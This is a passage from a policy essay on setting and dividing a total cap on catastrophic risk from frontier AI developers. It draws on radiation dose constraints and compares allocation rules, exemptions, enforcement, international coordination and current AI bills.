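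**A dominant source.** As with the 0.3 mSv dose constraint, limiting each developer to 30% of the cap is sure to keep the total within the cap if the riskiest developer supplies at least 30% of the total. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms building frontier systems. If their risks were about equal, each would supply only 10% to 20% of the total, and five firms at the constraint would reach 150% of the cap. Polborn's model does predict that competitors will settle on the same level of restraint, because a developer that is more careful than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer.

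One developer could still account for most of the total risk by being far ahead of the others or far more careless. If nine developers had 2 units each and the tenth had 200, bringing the tenth down to 30 would cut the total from 218 to 48. The constraint would then work much as the ICRP intended, but regulators can't count on the risk being concentrated in one developer.

**Separate exposure.** Every developer's risk reaches everyone, but dividing attackers among models can partly limit the total risk from deliberate misuse, as distance between nuclear plants limits a person's total dose. Suppose there is a fixed number of would-be attackers, and each uses only one developer's model. The German commission's argument about the hours in a year then applies, with attackers in place of hours. Suppose also that three models would create risks of 30, 20 and 10 units respectively if all the attackers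 used that model. The total risk then can't exceed 30 units, however the attackers divide themselves.

The argument fails if attackers combine models or if more models attract more attackers. Williams and colleagues think combining models probably gives attackers some extra benefit, because different models may have complementary strengths. The argument also doesn't cover accidents. Williams and colleagues reason that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second could double that chance.

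Frontier AI systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so for now an authority could probably list their developers more easily than a German official could list every source of radiation that reaches a house. The list would include developers outside the United States. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks, including companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates and a laboratory in Shanghai. If 13 developers were each at the constraint, their total would be 390 units.

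Nobody knows how many AI developers there will be in five years. To guarantee a total cap of 100 units, the constraint on each developer would have to be 20 units for five developers, 10 for ten and 7.7 for thirteen, so each new developer would tighten the constraint on all the others. The German commission raised the same objection to a general dose constraint. The objection is more serious for AI, because every new developer adds to the same total, while a new radiation source affects only its own neighbourhood.

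A standard constraint of 30 units would therefore keep the total under the cap only by luck. The authority would have to track the running total and set each developer's constraint accordingly.

### Whether fairness still supports a constraint

The ICRP's fairness argument for dose constraints doesn't apply to a catastrophe that affects everyone alike. People face the same total risk whether one developer contributes 90 units of risk or three contribute 30 each.

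A smaller catastrophe could still harm people unequally. For example, an engineered disease might kill more people where hospitals are poor. Limiting how much risk each developer contributes does little to prevent this, since all the developers' systems could endanger the same vulnerable people.

Unequal benefit is a reason to lower the total cap or to pay the people who bear the risk and gain nothing. It doesn't explain why no single developer should supply more than 30 units, even though the ICRP's constraint bands take benefit into account.

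*Risk Contracts*, an online post whose author admits that the idea sounds crazy, proposes that anyone who wants to do something that might destroy the world should have to buy the right from others. In the discussion below the post, the author suggests giving every person alive in 2016 a budget of 10⁻¹⁵, a one in a quadrillion chance of destroying the world. For about 7.4 billion people, the total is 7.4 in a million. A single developer operating at the illustrative constraint would need four times that total for one year. The numbers are fanciful, but when regulators divide a cap among companies, it is easy to miss the question the post raises of who owned the risk before the companies received it.

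A constraint does not make the public safer by spreading the risk among several developers. Suppose every estimate has a 10% chance of being ten times too low. One developer with an estimated 90 units then has an average true risk of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 900, or 171 units. Three developers with an estimated 30 units each have an average true risk of 57 units each, for the same total of 171. Buying shares in several companies protects an investor from one large loss, but here any one of the three developers can cause the whole loss.

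The other reason for constraints is to leave room for other developers. With a constraint of 30 units each, at least four developers are needed to use up a cap of 100. That keeps one company from holding all the permission to build powerful AI, which would matter a lot to people who worry about monopoly prices or concentrated power. But this benefit concerns competition and power, and the constraint may even make AI development less safe. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger. An enforced cap would limit that harm, since the total could not exceed 100 units however many developers shared it, but regulators would have to enforce it against four or more racing companies instead of one.

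### Ways to divide the cap

Any rule for dividing the cap makes some developers richer and others poorer:

| Rule | Who gains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Small and cautious developers | Companies can split up to claim more shares |
| In proportion to capability | The leading developers | It rewards building more dangerous systems |
| In proportion to public benefit | Developers of, say, medical tools | Someone has to predict and compare the benefits |
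| Auction | Developers with the most to spend, and the treasury | Cautious developers with little money may be shut out |
| Reserve for newcomers | Future developers and their customers | Existing developers get less, and the reserve may sit idle |

Giving more capable developers larger shares of the cap is the easiest rule to defend to the leading companies, because it disrupts them least. It is also the worst rule for safety, because a developer could increase its share by building a more powerful system. Mehta instead proposes the strictest requirements for the developers whose failure would do the most damage.

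Dividing the cap by benefit is attractive in principle because it would give the permitted risk to the developers who do the most good with it. This resembles the justification rule in radiation protection, but a regulator would have to rank the benefits as well as check that they outweigh the harm. Ranking them would be hard because a general-purpose system is likely to have benefits in almost every field, and every developer would claim them.

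**Equal shares and an auction compared.** Suppose five developers together create 160 units of risk, and the cap is 100. The authority reserves 10 units for newcomers and divides the other 90. Developers can reduce their risk by paying for safeguards or giving up sales, which costs some of them much more per unit than others. Under equal shares, each may use 18 units. In the auction, each may buy up to 30 units, the per-developer constraint, and all buyers pay the highest losing bid. Developer D makes that bid, $5 million a unit, because above that price it would rather remove its own risk.

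| Developer | Risk now | Cost of removing a unit | Equal shares: units used | Equal shares: cost | Auction: units bought | Auction: cost, including payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $50m | 18 | $2,100m | 30 | $1,650m |
| B | 40 | $30m | 18 | $660m | 30 | $450m |
| C | 30 | $10m | 18 | $120m | 30 | $150m |
| D | 20 | $5m | 18 | $10m | 0 | $100m |
| E | 10 | $2m | 10 | $0 | 0 | $20m |
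| Total | 160 | | 82 | $2,890m | 90 | $2,370m |

A and B gain from the auction, and the other three lose. D and E have to remove all their risk, which in practice might mean leaving the market. The government receives $450 million of the $2,370 million, so the real cost of reducing risk is $1,920 million, a third less than under equal shares. The public faces slightly more risk, because under equal shares E leaves 8 of its units unused.

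Without the constraint, A would buy 60 units at the auction and B the remaining 30, and the real cost would fall to $720 million. The constraint adds $1,200 million to that cost, but it keeps C in the market and prevents A from holding most of the cap.

Developers could also receive equal shares and trade them. D and E would each sell their 18 units to the other three, producing the same allocation as the auction, but the small developers would receive the money. At $7 million a unit, E would receive $126 million and spend only $20 million on removing its own risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions such sales as a source of income for young companies. However, its allowances are for the computing power companies use to serve consumers, and its aim is efficiency rather than protection from catastrophe.

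*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier so that a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing. Auction revenue could fund inspectors and testing facilities in countries that have none, giving a little of the benefit to people who bear the risk but own no shares in AI companies.

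A major advantage of using computing power is that cloud companies already meter and bill it. Christoph acknowledges that it is not the same as harm, so the multiplier has to account for how dangerous each system is. If evaluators set the multiplier for a dangerous system at 2 when it should be 20, the developer can stay within its permits and create ten times the intended risk. Europe's carbon market had a simpler problem in its early years, when governments issued too many permits and the price collapsed. It recovered after regulators tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Regulators may not be able to correct a cap on catastrophic risk in the same way, because one bad year could do irreversible harm.

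Trade also moves the permitted risk towards developers that find it most expensive to reduce. In the example these are A and B, and in reality they would probably be the companies with the newest and least understood systems. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but an estimate of 30 units of risk is much less certain for a company with an untested system than for one with a familiar system. *Risk Contracts* proposes a partial remedy, in which a seller would lose some of its own budget to cover the chance that the buyer breaks the rules. The seller would lose more of its budget if the buyer were unreliable, though somebody would still have to estimate the chance of a breach.

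For these reasons, equal shares without trading seem the better way to start, even at a higher cost. Trading could follow if estimates became good enough for a unit to represent roughly the same risk at every company. Companies under common control would again have to count as one developer.

**Room for newcomers.** A reserve of 10 units could admit two newcomers at 5 units each, and a third would have to wait. If shares lasted only a year, the authority could instead divide the cap again each year among the developers then active. This would be fairer to latecomers than the first-come system that site-by-site radiation licences can produce, but developers would find it harder to plan systems that take several years to build. Yearly shares also wouldn't work for models whose weights are already public.

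A developer with 18 units would have to divide them again among its own systems and kinds of danger. *CENTRY* (2026) sets out a simple version for a single AI system, in which the total risk budget is the sum of separate budgets for data, hardware and models. Producing the figures would be much harder than adding them, because a company would have to express cyberattacks, engineered diseases and loss of control as probabilities of the same severe outcome. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies' frameworks mostly treat each danger separately and often include no method for combining them. They also list the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved measurement problem.

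### Exempting small developers

A ten-person firm that adapts an existing model to book dental appointments should not have to prove that it will not cause a catastrophe. But a thousand small exemptions could together exempt a large amount of risk.

The radiation exemption level of 10 µSv a year is 1% of the public dose limit, but the same ratio would not suit AI developers. One person is usually exposed to only a few exempt radiation sources, while the risk from every exempt AI developer may reach everyone. The 1% ratio would exempt any developer with a risk of 1 unit or less, so a hundred exempt developers could fill the whole cap, and a thousand could reach ten times the cap.

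The authority could instead decide how much risk all exempt developers may create together, say 5 units, and subtract it from the cap before dividing the rest. With 500 exempt developers, the average would be 0.01 units each, or 1 in 100 million a year. No regulator could check a probability that small for a single firm. Assessing the whole class at once would be more practical. The authority would define which kinds of system qualify, examine a sample of them and judge whether all such systems together could plausibly exceed 5 units. The old radiation guidance had a similar safeguard, a test of the collective dose from a practice. If the class doubled in size or its systems became more capable, the authority would repeat the assessment and might narrow the exemption.

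Most small developers build on models that larger companies have trained. The authority could count the risk from ordinary use of those models against the supplier's constraint, since the supplier already has one and knows the model best. The dental firm would then need an exemption only for any danger it added, such as by removing a safeguard or connecting the model to laboratory equipment. This would greatly reduce the number of risks in the exempt class. It would also give suppliers a reason to care about what their customers do, although a company that publishes its weights has few ways to find out.

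Another reason Mehta wants to keep small and open-source projects free of heavy paperwork is that high compliance costs could leave the market to the few companies able to pay them. The proposal ties a developer's duties to a score that multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. This moving scale makes it harder for developers to stop just short of a threshold, but an exemption that protects a fixed cap needs a fixed scale. If the leading systems became twice as autonomous, an older model's score would fall by half, and the model might become exempt without being any safer.

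Even if the threshold is fixed, some developers will try to stay below it. Christoph warns that companies might split large workloads to do so. A developer's small size is also weak evidence of low risk when a few people can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards. The exemption should therefore depend on what a system can do and who can use it, rather than on how many people the developer employs.

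## Who could set and enforce a total cap on AI risk

Dose limits apply only to activities that someone has already judged to do more good than harm. Article 19 of the European radiation directive requires governments to make that judgement for each new class of practice before anyone adopts it, and to consider reviewing existing classes when important new evidence appears. In Britain a minister makes the judgement. In 2010 the energy secretary judged that two new reactor designs, the AP1000 and the EPR, would do more good than harm, and licences for particular sites came later.

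No government has made such a decision about the most capable AI systems. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, much as the ICRP condemns radioactive toys and jewellery. But companies in the EU may start a new use of AI unless the law forbids or restricts it, whereas they may not start a new class of radiation practice until a government has found it justified.

### Whether a cap would license an unjustified risk

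The illustrative cap of 100 units allows a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills at least a million people. At that level of risk, companies would impose at least 100 expected deaths a year, or 800,000 if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. A government that wrote this cap into law would seem to approve those deaths without having asked what people get in return.

It also would not have asked most of the people at risk for their consent. A nuclear plant's neighbours rarely consent individually either, but they can usually vote in the country that licenses the plant. Most people exposed to AI risk cannot vote in any country that hosts a leading developer.

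Supporters of a cap usually argue that the law already lets AI companies impose any total risk, including one far above 100 units. A published figure at least gives voters and foreign governments something to dispute. This is a good argument for stating the total, but it doesn't make the risk worth taking. Companies might also come to see the cap as an amount of risk they are entitled to impose.

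A better arrangement would keep the two decisions separate, so that a new class of AI system needed both a finding that it does more good than harm and enough room under the cap. Even then, a regulator who compared only the total benefit of a class with its total risk could miss how little benefit some systems in it add. Suppose the first general-purpose agent on the market brings benefits worth $500 billion a year, while the tenth, which is nearly identical, adds $5 billion by pushing down prices. If each adds 10 units of risk, the tenth uses as much of the cap as the first for 1% of the benefit. The problem is smaller for reactors, since a tenth power station produces about as much electricity as the first.

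### Which jobs exist for AI

Radiation protection divides the work among several kinds of body, and AI has counterparts for only some of them:

| Job | Radiation | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the science | The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation | The UN's scientific panel on AI, created in 2025 |
| Recommend a number | ICRP | None |
| Make the number law | National governments | None has set a total |
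| License and inspect | Bodies such as the NRC and ONR | The EU's AI Office, and a new American regulator if Congress creates one |
| Reduce risk further | Operators | Developers |

The UN panel is a poor candidate to recommend a cap because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. A body like the ICRP would be easy enough to found, since it would need no legal powers, but finding a basis for its numbers would be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

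AI developers do much of the work that governments do in radiation protection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU's code of practice for advanced AI lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. An employer may also set its own radiation dose constraint for workers, but only below a legal limit. In a September 2026 letter signed by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

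A government would need staff and information to do that. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the AI Act. They admired Britain's AI Security Institute for its technical staff, but the institute had no regulation to enforce. Information may be harder to get. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript in which Byrne, a British MP, tells the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. An authority that had to add up every company's risk could not work from redacted reports, so it would need a legal right to the originals.

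The body that sets and enforces the cap would also need some independence from the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because the two roles conflicted. The three main American AI bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose mission includes promoting American business.

### Risk from other countries

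Radiation rules handle foreign sources mainly through consultation. Under the IAEA's standards, a government whose plant could expose people abroad must include them in its assessment and arrange to exchange information with the country affected. Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty requires an EU country that plans to discharge radioactive waste to send data to the European Commission, which gives an opinion on whether the discharge could contaminate another member state.

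That is usually enough for routine discharges, because distance has diluted them by the time they cross a border. It did not help after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Britain's dose limit did not bind a Soviet reactor, so British authorities could only reduce the harm at home. They restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

For a catastrophe with worldwide effects, every foreign AI developer is like that reactor. Suppose American developers create 70 units of risk and developers elsewhere create 60. The Americans comply with a national cap of 100 units, yet everyone in the United States faces 130. Congress could instead count foreign risk against the cap, but American developers would then have to cut their risk to 40. Each unit that another country added would force American companies to give up one of theirs, so a reckless competitor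 abroad could drive them out of business.

Control over a large market helps a little. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their models there. But Europeans would be just as exposed to an engineered disease if the attackers had designed it with a model that was never sold in Europe.

Only an agreement that divided a worldwide total among countries would limit the total AI risk each person faces. Because few countries have leading developers, such an agreement is more feasible than it sounds. Governments would still have to accept more than radiation protection has ever required of them, since a lax cap on AI risk in one country endangers people everywhere. The ICRP can leave the choice of dose limits to each government because a lax limit mostly endangers that country's own residents.

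### What current laws and bills limit

None of the main laws and proposals appears to cap the combined risk from all developers.

**The European Union.** The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a developer to define risk tiers for each kind of danger, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The overall risk covers the different dangers from one model but not the risk from competitors' models, although the developer must consider how its own model might interact with them. The developer must also explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, which is a narrower task than showing that the model's benefits outweigh them.

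The drafters expected the code to cover 5 to 15 companies. If each had one model and accepted a risk of 100 units, the total would be between 500 and 1,500 units, yet every company would comply. The estimates might also be impossible to add, because the code accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of probabilities.

Some of the code's exemptions make sense for a single model but not for a cap on total risk. A company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download. It can also skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access, if a new model is about as safe as one that has already passed, even though the new model adds its own risk. The code requires companies to set their criteria in advance, which CSET considers an advantage because they can't suddenly relax them just before a release. Companies can still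 update their frameworks, as long as they record what they changed and why.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, and sets no maximum probability of such an incident, either for one developer or for all developers combined.

The US federal government already approves AI models informally. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not released the framework behind it. As of October 2026, outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it capped total risk.

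*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and describes no limit on combined risk in any of them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government standards.

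The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. This is the closest any of the bills comes to controlling total risk. But a limit on growth doesn't cap the level that companies eventually reach. If CAISI let each developer increase its computing power by 50% a year, each could use 7.6 times as much after five years, and new developers would add to that. CAISI could get closer to a total cap by limiting each company's computing power outright and adjusting the limits as companies joined, though computing power is only loosely related to risk. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's timing its biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

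Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Small risks would never meet that test, however many accumulated. For example, a hundred models at 2 units each would reach twice the illustrative cap without any of them posing an imminent danger.

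**Britain.** Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four parts, none of which includes a number: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves good ends. Burnham presented them to MPs as the start of a conversation, and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this, and the passages he read contain no probability. The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these could still include a figure.

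| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it bounds | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Risks from one model | The developer |
| SB 53 | Law | No level of risk | The developer |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Each advanced model, before release | The federal government |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Models the government finds dangerous | No binding federal standard |
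| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Each model, and possibly a company's rate of growth | The federal government |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | No level of risk so far | Not yet decided |

### When every developer complies and the total is too high

The review that follows an exceeded dose constraint is quite easy to apply to AI. If a model fails its developer's own criteria, the EU code requires the developer to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

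Treating an exceeded limit as a violation of the law is harder to copy for AI, because nobody can observe the total risk the way a badge records a worker's dose. Even if the true risk were 1% a year, a hundred times the illustrative cap, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. The authority would have to enforce the cap through estimates, and could punish only what it could prove, such as concealed test results or an unauthorised release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties for violations of the SAFE AI Act. Penalties after a catastrophe could not replace enforcement beforehand, because no company could pay for the harm. At the roughly $10 million per life implied by the NRC's figures, a million deaths come to about $10 trillion.

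The total can also exceed the cap even if no developer exceeds its own limit. Suppose each developer may create up to 30 units of risk, and five developers create 18 each, for a total of 90. Researchers then find a way around a safeguard that all five use, and the authority raises its estimate for each to 27. Every developer is still under 30, but the total is now 135.

The developers have to cut 35 units between them. If the newest had to stop first, the total would fall only to 108, so the next newest would also have to cut 8. That rule protects early developers even if the newcomers are the most careful. The authority could look for the cheapest cuts instead, but it would need to know each company's costs and might spend months arguing about them. An equal percentage cut, from 27 units to 20 for each developer, is cruder but much quicker. It seems the best first response, and companies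 could trade or appeal afterwards.

Some developers may be unable to cut their risk. If all 27 of one developer's units came from models that people had already downloaded, the other four developers would have to cut their combined risk by about a third, from 108 units to 73. Those four could reasonably ask that developer to compensate them, and the authority could bar it from releasing new models until the total came down.

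Any of these rules would require the legal power to order cuts from compliant companies, which the current proposals seem to lack. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece on an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that an attorney general could ask a court to block a model if a licensed verifier found it too dangerous to release. None of the five developers has such a model, and each could tell the court that it had obeyed every rule. Licences would also have to state from the start that a developer's share could shrink. The verifiers in that version of the Act would report at least twice a year, which may be too seldom for a running total, since one discovery about a shared safeguard could raise it by half overnight.

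### Whether to average over five years

A developer might ask to average its risk over five years, as the workers' dose limit allows, and use 500 units in the first year and none in the next four.

The developer is right about the arithmetic. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is 0.05% whether the developers take the risk all at once or spread it evenly. Small probabilities can be added over time, just as doses can.

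But averaging relies on lower risk in later years to make up for a high first year, and with AI the later years may not be lower. An employer can move a worker with a high dose to an office job, but a company that has just launched its most powerful system is unlikely to switch everything off for four years. If it has published the model's weights, it can't switch off the copies other people hold. Timing also matters because an irreversible catastrophe in the first year would deprive people of the four years they would otherwise have had, and of any safety research done in those years.

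Errors are also harder to correct if the whole allowance is used in the first year. Suppose the authority learns in the second year that it had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. If it allowed 100 units in the first year, the public has faced a true risk of 1,000 units, and the authority can still tighten the rules for the remaining four years. If it allowed all 500 units in the first year, the public has already faced 5,000.

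Letting developers save up unused risk has a similar flaw. After four years at 20 units, they could use 420 in the fifth, more than four times the yearly cap of 100, even though the quiet years would not make the fifth any safer. Britain's nuclear inspectors do not accept averaging a short period of high risk over a longer one, and for the same reason a cap on AI risk would probably need to apply to each month as well as each year.

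There could still be good reasons to exceed the cap briefly. For example, releasing a powerful model to defenders might let them repair software before attackers found the flaws. The authority could allow an exception if the developer showed that the release would reduce risk in later years by more than it increased risk now. An automatic right to average risk over several years would let the developer exceed the cap without showing this.
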